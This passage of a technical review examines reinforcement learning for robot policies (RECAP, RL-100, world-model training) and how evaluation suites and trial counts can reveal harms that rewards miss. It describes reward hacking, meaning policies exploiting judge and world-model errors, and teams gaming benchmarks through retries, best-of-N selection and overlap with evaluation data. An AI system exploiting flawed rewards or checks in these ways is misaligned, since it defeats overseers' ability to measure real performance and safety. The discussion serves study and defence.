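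For most tasks, the team sets a threshold that marks about 40% of the practice data as positive. The VLA then learns by imitation from all the data, with the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" as an extra input. When the finished policy runs, this input is always positive, so the robot acts as it did in the positive examples. The operator's corrections always count as positive because the team assumes that experts correct the robot well.

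This procedure limits how far the policy can move in one round, without a separate KL penalty. If 40% of the actions recorded in a situation are positive, imitating only those multiplies an action's probability by at most 2.5. The KL divergence for that decision is ln 2.5, or 0.92 nats. Small changes still add up over many decisions and several rounds, so Amin and colleagues restart both networks from their pretrained versions each round to reduce drift. The policy can also amplify the effect of the positive label at run time, but they found that strong amplification could make the robot's motions too aggressive.

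They measured success rate and throughput, the number of successes per hour. The last column compares the final policy with the one fine-tuned on demonstrations:

| Task | Time limit | Practice attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 300 without corrections in each of two rounds | Throughput up by 50%, success above 90% |
| Varied laundry, tested on a button-up shirt | 500 s | 450 without corrections, 287 with | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
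| Double espresso | 200 s | 414 without corrections, 429 with | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Box assembly | 600 s | 600 without corrections and 360 with, in each of two rounds | Throughput doubled, about 90% success at folding and at labelling |

The robot also made espresso for 13 hours and folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours.

### What RECAP's reward leaves out

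RECAP's reward covers only success and time. Raters judge each attempt on several aspects of quality, and the team combines these ratings into the success label, so human preferences affect the reward only if they change that label. The reward has no separate terms for motor heat, contact force or wear.

The constant $C_{\text{fail}}$ sets the trade-off between speed and reliability. The paper does not give its value, but if it were 10,000 steps, or 200 seconds at the robot's 50 steps a second, finishing ten seconds sooner would be worth about as much as lowering the failure rate by five percentage points. Faster movements also tend to need more torque, which this reward does not penalize.

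Human labels make some exploits harder. If the value network overrates a half-folded shirt, the software will mark the actions that lead to it as positive, even in attempts that fail. But raters label those attempts as failures, and the value network trains on their labels in the next round, which should lower its prediction. The labels do not protect against faults that raters cannot see or do not count. The reported success rates also rely on human raters, so they would not reflect those faults either.

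One RECAP experiment tested whether a stricter success label could remove a known fault. The robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar centred and facing up, starting from a position where the earlier policy often failed to do this. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, this improvement came from RL without corrections, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment, so corrections may have helped. The fault was present before RL, so removing it is not evidence that RECAP prevents reward hacking.

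### RL-100 and RLinf-VLA

*RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a separate diffusion policy for each of eight real-robot tasks, including folding towels, pouring nuts and unscrewing a nut from a bolt. Each policy first imitated between 29 and 400 demonstrations, then went through several rounds of RL on recorded attempts, followed by a short period of RL on new ones.

For seven of the tasks, a person pressed a key when the robot succeeded, which gave a reward of 1. The team added a small penalty for every step and another for actions that differed from the average of recent ones. The team says the second penalty was meant to stabilize control. It discourages jitter, so it might also reduce wear on the hardware.

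The eighth task was to push a T-shaped block into a slot, and its reward was a hand-written formula:

$$r_t = \big(e^{-3d}-1\big) + r_{\text{static}} - 5\,\lVert a_t - a_{t-1}\rVert^2$$

Here $d$ measures how far the block is from its target position and angle, $a_t$ is the action, and $r_{\text{static}}$ is −1 whenever the block barely moves. The position term never falls below −1, so pushing the block smoothly in the wrong direction for a single step is penalized no more than leaving it still. This prevents the robot from stalling but could have encouraged pointless pushing. The final policy put the block in the slot in every trial, so it evidently did not just push the block around pointlessly.

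To guard against bad updates, RL-100 also predicts the return of each updated policy while training on recorded attempts, and accepts the update only if the prediction rises by at least 5%. The prediction uses a learned model of the robot's dynamics and the same value estimates that guided the update, so an error in those estimates could let a bad update pass.

Average success rose from 67.8% after imitation to 91.8% after training on recorded attempts and 100% after the final stage. All 1,000 trials that Lei and colleagues ran with two versions of the final policies succeeded. However, most tasks had only 50 trials per version, and 50 consecutive successes are compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%. For towel folding, 250 consecutive successes lower that limit to about 1.2%.

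Both pipelines need people to judge attempts and reset the scene. *RLinf-VLA* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by training in simulation. The open-source framework connects several VLAs, simulators and RL algorithms, so a developer can change one part without rewriting the others. The simulator returns the reward after each action. A designer can give a sequence of actions one shared reward or reward each action separately.

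One model trained with the framework succeeded in 98.11% of attempts across 130 tasks in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks. Another had a 97.66% success rate on 25 tasks in the ManiSkill simulator. A simulator can check success from the true positions of objects, which avoids the errors of a reward model. But someone has to build the simulated task, and the policy may still exploit inaccurate physics.

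### Training inside generated video

A learned world model like SafeDojo's can replace both the physical robot and the hand-built simulator. The policy can then exploit two kinds of error. The reward model may misjudge a video, and the video may show something that would not happen in reality, such as a spoon sliding into a bowl that the gripper never reached.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines the second problem in much the same way as Skalse and colleagues defined hackable rewards. A world model is exploitable if one policy ranks above another under the model but below it under the real dynamics. The paper proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable for large sets of policies. Even for finite sets, the conditions that rule out reward hacking do not rule out exploitation of the world model. The paper also derives a horizon within which a policy can avoid a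 weaker form of exploitation.

Long rollouts are riskier because each prediction builds on earlier ones. *WoVR* (2026) warns that prediction errors accumulate and that the policy can exploit them. If each group of eight generated frames had a 2% chance of containing a serious error, a rollout of 164 frames, the average in one set of LIBERO tasks, would have about a 34% chance of containing at least one. For the 472 frames of LIBERO's long tasks, the chance would be about 70%.

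Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, tested whether a world model could help a policy learn tasks that the world model had never seen. For a real arm, they trained the world model on public robot recordings and about four hours of video in which an operator moved objects freely. Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose VLM, judged five times whether each generated video showed success, and the rollout earned a reward only if at least four verdicts were positive.

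The policy trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which generates eight rollouts from the same starting image and raises the probability of actions from rollouts with above-average rewards. After training in generated video, the robot succeeded in 86 of 120 real trials across four tasks, compared with 60 before.

#### Why false positives matter more than missed successes

As with Demo2Reward, a judge that misses successes at random slows learning but leaves the right incentive. A worse error is to accept one kind of failure, such as dropping a spoon behind a bowl, where the camera can't see it. That failure gets the same reward as a success, so if it is also easier, training will make it more common.

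Missed successes can also harm training. A judge that always rejects one correct method makes the robot less likely to use it, and a judge that rejects nearly everything leaves little to learn from. Wang, Yu and colleagues therefore want high precision (the share of accepted rollouts that succeeded), with enough recall (the share of successful rollouts that the judge accepts) to provide a useful signal.

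They measured precision and recall on about 10,000 LIBERO simulator videos for each group of tasks. On the Object tasks, which introduce new objects, Qwen3-VL had a precision of 90.6% and a recall of 91.8%. On the Goal tasks, which introduce new instructions, the figures were 61.1% and 24.5%. If half of the rollouts in each group were successful, the model would reward 92% of successful rollouts and 10% of failed ones on the Object tasks. On the Goal tasks, it would reward 25% and 16%, so the reward would push the policy toward success much more weakly.

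The training results help separate errors in the video from errors in the judge. When the world model had seen no data from the target tasks, training raised success on the Object tasks by only 0.8 percentage points. The judge was accurate on these tasks, but the world model predicted the unfamiliar objects poorly. Fine-tuning the world model on 500 rollouts from the target tasks increased the gain to 33.4 points. On the Goal tasks, fine-tuning increased the gain only from 8.0 to 11.2 points, probably because the weak judge was the main problem there.

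Precision and recall did not always predict the training results. Robometer, a reward model, had 27.5% precision and 8.9% recall on the Goal tasks. If half of the rollouts were successful, it would reward failures more often than successes. Yet training on its rewards raised success on these tasks by 9.6 points with one world model and 1.0 with another. This may be because the precision and recall figures pool ten tasks, while GRPO compares only rollouts of the same task.

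#### Filtering out false successes

The team also found a way to detect some errors in the generated video. When the judge accepts a rollout, the software regenerates the video from the same actions with different random noise. If the judge rejects the new version, the rollout does not affect training.

Suppose a failed movement looks like a success in 20% of the videos generated from it. If the errors are independent, the movement will pass both checks only 4% of the time. The method works because errors caused by random noise rarely occur twice. It does not help when the judge consistently accepts the wrong object, because both videos will show the same mistake.

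Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, reduce the reward for unreliable video instead of discarding the rollout. They trained a network to predict a score $H$ between 0 and 1, which is higher when generated frames are likely to differ from real ones. The reward $R$ becomes

$$\hat R = (1-\alpha H)\,R$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the reduction. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $H = 0.5$, a reward of 1 falls to 0.85.

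The reduction can have no effect under GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If a false success is the only rewarded rollout in a group of eight, lowering its reward from 1 to 0.85 scales the average and the standard deviation equally, so its advantage stays the same and the policy learns just as much from it. The reduction matters only when other rollouts in the group also earn rewards.

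On three groups of LIBERO tasks, this method averaged a 63.7% success rate, compared with 60.9% for a version of WoVR that also kept its world model fixed. Chen, Liu and colleagues chose $\alpha$ separately for each group, which may have favoured their method. A real Unitree G1 robot succeeded in 32 of 40 trials with HaWMPO and 29 with WoVR, too small a difference to rule out chance.

Some developers use RL to improve the world model itself, which creates another opportunity for reward hacking. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) shows generated videos that scored highly despite violating the task. A policy later trained in such a world model could learn from errors that the world model's RL training had made more common.

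### Does combining signals reduce hacking?

The four pipelines described most fully here combine several signals, but mostly to raise success. "Unreported" in this table means that the paper describes no such measure:

| System | Source of reward | Use of demonstrations | Constraints | Treatment of wear | Independent evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECAP, Amin and colleagues | People's success labels and time taken | Starting policy and later training data | Unreported | Unreported | Unreported |
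| RL-100, Lei and colleagues | A person's key press, with penalties for time and jitter; a formula for one task | Starting policy and first data for RL | No cost limit reported; early stops for safety | Jitter penalty; effect on wear unreported | Unreported |
| RLinf-VLA, Zang and colleagues | Simulator | Starting policy | PPO and GRPO, its main algorithms, set no cost limit | Training is in simulation, where hardware does not wear out | Public benchmarks, run by the developers |
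| Task-agnostic world model, Wang, Yu and colleagues | A VLM's verdict on generated video | Starting policy; optional data for the world model | Unreported | Unreported | True success in a simulator, measured by the developers |

As the drawer experiment showed, a higher success rate is weak evidence against reward hacking. A better test would remove one signal at a time and count how often the robot does something harmful that the reward does not measure.

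Most of the ablations in these papers do not isolate the effect of individual signals. Amin and colleagues compared RECAP with two other ways of training on the same data, including PPO, and RECAP achieved much higher throughput. However, they did not train the same task with and without corrections. RL-100's ablations vary the camera input, the noise and the network but keep every reward term.

Wang, Yu and colleagues come closer, because they changed the judge and removed the check with different noise. These are average success rates over four groups of LIBERO tasks:

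| Reward used in training | World model without target data | World model with ten target demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 43.4% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-VL with the noise check | 52.3% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-VL without the check | 49.4% | 54.5% |
| Robometer without the check | 50.6% | 53.2% |
| Classifier trained on ten demonstrations, without the check | 31.7% | 40.0% |

Removing the check lowered success by almost three points on average and by five to six points on the long tasks, where errors have more time to accumulate. This drop would be expected if the check removes false successes, but the team did not report how often the policy earned false rewards with and without it, so the table does not measure hacking directly. The classifier's poor result also shows that adding demonstrations is not automatically a safeguard. The classifier learned what expert recordings look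 like and misjudged the less tidy generated videos.

Wu, Yuan and colleagues found that their three learned rewards worked worse together than alone. They also checked whether each reward model stayed accurate after a policy had trained on it. The progress model's AUROC for agreement with the simulator rose from 0.874 on rollouts from the starting policy to 0.950 on rollouts from the trained policy, and the completion model's rose from 0.660 to 0.795. Widespread exploitation would probably have lowered these figures, but an overall AUROC can hide one common exploit, as it did for the drawer. The team did not report the same check for the combined reward.

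The most direct evidence comes from the drawer experiments, which counted wrong-object failures. There, combining the scores from Robometer and a small task-specific classifier worked no better than using the classifier alone.

The evidence is better for adding constraints to a task reward. SafeVLA and SafeDojo measured collisions separately from success and reduced them compared with training on task reward alone. Those results cover hazards that the designers had already chosen to penalize. For RECAP, a comparable experiment would train the espresso policy with and without the time penalty, then with and without corrections, and record motor temperature and peak force in every trial.

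## Evaluation suites that measure what the reward does not

Measuring motor temperature and peak force would give a team new information about an espresso policy trained with RECAP, because RECAP's reward includes neither. A policy's score on the reward it was trained on is weak evidence of how well it performs. Luo and colleagues used Robometer to score all their trained drawer policies. The average score rose by 0.137 after training on Robometer and by 0.062 after training on the simulator's completion score, so a team that relied on Robometer would have released the policies trained on it. But the simulator's joint positions, which Robometer never received, showed that their success rate had risen less than the other group's and their wrong-object failures had risen far more.

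A second learned judge may not help, because RoboReward-8B also gave high scores for opening the wrong drawer. An independent test needs a measurement whose errors have a different cause, such as a position sensor on each drawer.

A team can use an evaluation suite to decide whether to release a trained policy. Before training starts, the team fixes the tasks, the number of trials and a limit for each measurement, and a policy passes only if it stays within every limit. Combining the results into one score would let a high success rate offset a hard impact. Some research suites already keep their results separate. According to the survey *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), Safety-Gymnasium reports task reward and constraint cost separately, and SafeManip checks whether a robot enters prohibited states or does things in the wrong order.

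### A measurement list for the four aims

For the drawer robot, a suite could record the following:

| Aim | What to record | Instrument | Result to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | How far the requested drawer is open, a few seconds after the arm lets go | Position sensor | Success rate with its interval |
| Task success | The type of each failure, such as wrong object, dropped object or no progress | People labelling video, or sensors on the other drawers | Rate of each type before and after training |
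| Safety | Every contact with anything except the handle | Force sensors | Highest force in each rollout |
| Safety | Violations of limits on force, speed, joint range and distance from people | Robot logs and external sensors | Share of rollouts with any violation |
| Wear | Peak temperature of each motor | The motors' own sensors | Hottest motor, and time until shutdown |
| Human preference | Choices between two policies by people who don't know which is which | Live trials or paired videos | Share preferring each policy, and how far people disagree |

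Motors can take well over an hour to overheat, so the suite should include at least one run that repeats the task until motor temperatures settle or the battery is empty. Gear wear develops even more slowly and needs separate checks every few months.

The definition of a failure is partly arbitrary, so Luo and colleagues checked that their wrong-object result held for every threshold of upper-drawer movement from 5 to 40 mm. They also ran the hardware trials of different policies in interleaved rounds, which keeps a change in lighting or a loosening gripper from favouring one policy.

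### What existing suites cover

In *RoboArena*, evaluators at seven universities compared pairs of policies from the same starting conditions without knowing which policy was which. RoboArena combined 612 such comparisons into a ranking of seven policies, allowing for differences in task difficulty. To check the ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on each task, for 4,284 rollouts in total. RoboArena's ranking agreed with the full set of rollouts better than a conventional test on 17 fixed tasks did.

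RoboArena's scores cover progress and preference but not force, heat or types of failure, although evaluators may mention a collision in their written comments. A trained evaluator tries each new policy first and steps in if it might damage the robot, so dangerous policies may never enter the ranking. The ranking does not show how close the other policies came to damaging the robot. Because scenes vary freely, RoboArena also can't isolate the effect of one factor, such as the camera angle.

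In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended blind comparisons to several types of robot, collecting 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites. They also fine-tuned policies on 100 demonstrations per task and ranked them on each robot. Agreement between these rankings was only 0.24, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Rankings from before fine-tuning also poorly predicted those afterwards. A team therefore has to test the final policy on the robot that will use it.

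*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines 42 simulated tasks with 18 tasks on real two-armed robots, and measures success and partial progress. In July 2026, the best of 30 policies succeeded in 8.8% of simulated attempts, compared with 76% for human operators. On the real robots, the best policy succeeded in 12.8% of trials, while people succeeded in all of them. Random backgrounds, lighting and clutter cut the progress score of the leading policy in simulation from 22.0 to 1.6 out of 100.

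Scores in simulation rose quickly after that. In September, *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* (2026) reported 35.7% success without demonstrations and 47.2% with one demonstration. *HexaShell* (2026) cautions that such results are not exactly comparable with official leaderboard scores, because researchers run their own episodes.

RoboDojo's protocol also leaves out some events that matter on a real robot. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) explains that an episode ends as soon as the success check passes, so a robot that knocks something over while withdrawing its arm still gets full marks. In the tests in *Auriga Technical Report* (2026), the simulation paused while the AI model deliberated, but the surroundings of a real robot would keep changing, for example as a person walked past.

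Models can score highly on LIBERO, the simulated benchmark behind several results in the previous section, by repeating memorized movements. The success rate on its standard tasks does not show whether they are doing this. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) changed the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings, and models that had scored over 90% fell to 0.0%. They still made grasping movements after an irrelevant item had replaced the target, and they behaved the same way when the instructions were corrupted.

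*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) provides 10,030 tasks that vary conditions in seven ways. *APT* (2026) reports 96.1% success for its policy on standard LIBERO. On LIBERO-Plus, the same policy scored 93.6% with new lighting, 80.1% with new object layouts, 77.6% with reworded instructions and 63.1% when the robot started in a different position. These tests separate sources of failure well, but they still measure only whether the policy completes the task.

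Google DeepMind's ASIMOV suites test whether a model recognizes physical danger. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which has questions about injuries, a robot's physical limits and risks that develop during a video. The paper's examples include a box too heavy to lift and a hot coffee that a robot should not hand to a child. According to *ARC* (2026), every major model tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, violated at least 30% of the constraints when it had to consider the robot's limits, physics and images together.

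Those models date from 2025. In July 2026, Parada announced ASIMOV-Agentic in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. It tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands, asks for help when unsure and predicts whether a task is possible. Parada called Gemini Robotics ER 2 the company's safest robotics model so far at following constraints and detecting people nearby. But its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use it for safety-critical work.

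A model that correctly answers questions about danger may still move a robot arm unsafely. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) notes that ASIMOV-Agentic lacks faults timed to occur during a task, and that the video test has a model predict when to intervene but doesn't measure how long a real robot takes to stop. Tests on robots provide some of the missing evidence. *Inspect Robots* (2026) gave six current models unsafe instructions for a pair of robot arms, and four refused to mutilate a human-shaped doll in most trials. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports more ordinary accidents. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into water, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip.

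A team could combine these suites to cover success, preference and some knowledge of danger. Their main scores don't include peak contact force or motor temperature, so the team would have to add its own sensors to measure those.

### What 20 or 120 trials can show

Many real-robot results rest on 20 trials per policy. For a measured success rate $\hat p$ in $n$ independent trials, a standard 95% interval (the Wilson interval) is

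$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

If a policy succeeds in 16 of 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 58% to 92%. Comparing two policies takes many more trials. A team needs about 290 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 80% and 70%.

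Rare harm is harder to measure, because most tests contain no examples of it. If harm occurs with probability $p$ per trial, the chance of seeing none in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 120 trials, the limit is 2.5%. The table shows what such limits would mean for a robot that someone uses 20 times a day, assuming that each test trial takes two minutes including the reset:

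| Trials without harm | Testing time | True rate could still be | Harmful events a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 minutes | 14% | About 1,000 |
| 120 | 4 hours | 2.5% | About 180 |
| 3,000 | 100 hours | 0.1% | About 7 |
| 30,000 | 1,000 hours | 0.01% | Fewer than 1 |

A team that runs 120 trials without a harmful event can say that harm probably occurs in fewer than one use in 40, but it cannot call the robot safe for daily use on that evidence. A single harmful event raises the number of trials needed, to about 4,700 for a limit of one in 1,000.

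These calculations also assume independent trials. Ten trials in one kitchen share lighting, cabinet and handle, so they provide less information than ten trials in different kitchens. If the correlation between trials in the same kitchen were 0.2, then 120 trials spread over 12 kitchens would provide about as much information as 43 independent ones, and the limit on the rate of harm would rise from 2.5% to about 7%.

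Testing alone is too slow to demonstrate the reliability that industrial safety standards require. Jindal and colleagues name IEC 61508 as a standard that robots should eventually meet. Its lowest level for a safety function in continuous use requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. Showing this by testing would take about 300,000 hours without a failure, or 125 days with 100 robots running around the clock. Engineers therefore also analyze how parts fail and use backup systems that do not depend on the policy.

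One way to make better use of a small number of trials is to create the hazard on purpose. In the earlier example, a child reaches into the drawer once in 1,000 uses. If a team puts a dummy hand there in all 120 trials and the robot never hits it, the robot would probably hit a child's hand less than 2.5% of the times one is there. The rate of harm from this hazard is then probably below one in 40,000 uses. This works only for hazards the team has thought of, and only if the dummy is realistic.

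The other is to record the size of each force, not only whether it exceeded the limit. If the limit is 60 newtons, a policy whose hardest contact in 120 trials was 20 newtons and one whose hardest was 58 both have no violations, but the second is closer to causing harm.

Simulation makes it practical to run thousands of trials. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.81 between eight policies' success in RoboDojo's simulator and their success on real robots. Contact measurements are less reliable. In 7 of 40 RoboDojo episodes with one policy, the physics engine produced false contacts, some of which threw objects at several metres per second. All seven episodes failed, and excluding them raised the policy's success rate from 40.0% to 48.5%. A suite that counts violent contacts in simulation needs to remove such cases first, or its count will include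 the simulator's errors.

### How a suite loses its independence

A team can pass a fixed test by repeating it. Suppose the test requires 120 trials without harm, and a policy causes harm in 2% of trials. The policy has a 9% chance of passing once and a 37% chance of passing at least one of five attempts. Keeping the results of every attempt fixes this, because five full attempts make 600 trials, which would contain about 12 harmful events on average.

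Choosing the best of several versions has a similar effect. If ten policies all have a true success rate of 80% and each gets 20 trials, the best result will average 93%. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) summarizes a study which found that some companies privately tested many variants on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard for language models, and published only the best. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that any substantial gain has to come from a better model. That is more plausible when the test is large, because with 2,000 trials each, the best of the ten equal policies would average only about 81%. Robot teams usually have closer to 20 trials, so they should test the chosen version again and report only the new result.

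Developers can also tune a system to the scoring rules. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), an AI agent practised seven RoboDojo tasks with access to the benchmark's public scoring rubric, which lists the stages that earn points. On new layouts it averaged 78.3 points out of 100, while the strongest policy on the leaderboard averaged 24.9. The paper discloses the agent's access to the rubric, and testing on new layouts rules out simple memorization. But the agent could practise specifically for the scored stages, so its score is weaker evidence about anything the rubric leaves out.

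Evaluation data can enter the reward too. RoboReward was trained partly on RoboArena's scored rollouts. If a team trains a policy with RoboReward and then tests it in RoboArena, the scenes will be new, but the reward model was trained to reproduce RoboArena evaluators' scores. Both the reward and the evaluation will probably miss faults that those evaluators overlook, such as a straining motor. The supply of such data is growing, and Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026) lists 10,783 rollouts with scores and preferences in the July release.

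The same concern applies to ASIMOV. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes post-training models on questions like those in the first ASIMOV benchmark, and Jindal and colleagues improved a model's results on ASIMOV-2.0 by post-training. This may well make the models safer, but a higher score could also reflect familiarity with the style of question. A developer would need a different kind of test, preferably on a robot, to distinguish safer behavior from familiarity.

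Evaluators can also distort results. In June 2026, Pertsch, one of RoboArena's maintainers, reported evidence of benchmark manipulation. Paxton (2026), in *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, explains that some teams that volunteered to compare policies often did not finish the comparisons assigned to them. Neither describes which comparisons went missing, but a policy that wins half its comparisons would appear to win two thirds if half its losses were missing. Auriga's tests on RoboDojo avoid this problem by counting every case without an official score as a failure.

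### Hidden tasks, fresh scenes and outside evaluators

Hidden tests make memorization harder. RoboDojo checks submitted policies on secret layouts, and an entry counts as verified only if its developers also release the policy, the code and videos of the evaluation. *RoboColiseum* (2026), a separate simulated benchmark, changes its hidden scenes with every submission. If a policy does much worse on them than on the official scenes, the organizers may exclude it. *RoboColiseum* states that it did not test how well this check works. The comparison can also miss memorization, because with 50 episodes in each set and a success rate near one half, chance alone could plausibly produce a gap of up to 20 percentage points.

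Outsiders cannot check a hidden test or reproduce its results, and each published score gives developers a little information about it. Hidden scenes also do not make up for missing measurements. A policy that presses too hard on the cabinet will do the same in a hidden test kitchen, and it will still pass if nobody measures force.

Testing robots in new scenes avoids the need to keep one set of tasks secret for years. *HATCH* (Charania, 2026) proposes a robot escape room that entrants see for the first time during the test. Sensors confirm each step, and some tasks include decoys, so a robot that grabs everything scores zero. Entrants could run the test themselves if they submit uncut video and full sensor logs. The design would catch many failures where a robot handles the wrong object, but it scores only completed stages and time. New scenes also vary in difficulty, so a team comparing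 two policies has to run more trials or test both policies in every scene.

Outside evaluators have less reason to favour a policy, unless they are competitors. RoboArena keeps its costs down by giving a team one comparison of its own policy for each comparison it runs for others, so competitors evaluate one another's policies. RoboDojo excludes companies from its official evaluation and has three people score each real trial without knowing which policy they are watching. Nvidia's staff run all the tests for the company's RoboLab benchmark. As Paxton points out, this prevents entrants from submitting false results but limits how many policies can be tested, and Nvidia's own model was in first place.

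Professional evaluation is expensive. Nguyen and colleagues use up to 30 full-time operators and more than 100 robots. By choosing the most informative pairs of policies to compare, they reduced the number of trials needed for a fairly stable ranking from about 1,000 to between 400 and 500. This does not reduce the number of clean trials needed to show that harm is rare.

Most teams can run smaller outside tests. Setting up a small benchmark and running a first model with the software in *Inspect Robots* took under two days, and each further model took three to eight hours. A team could use its own suite throughout development and save the outside test for the version it intends to release. If that version fails, the team should use new scenes for the next attempt and publish both results.
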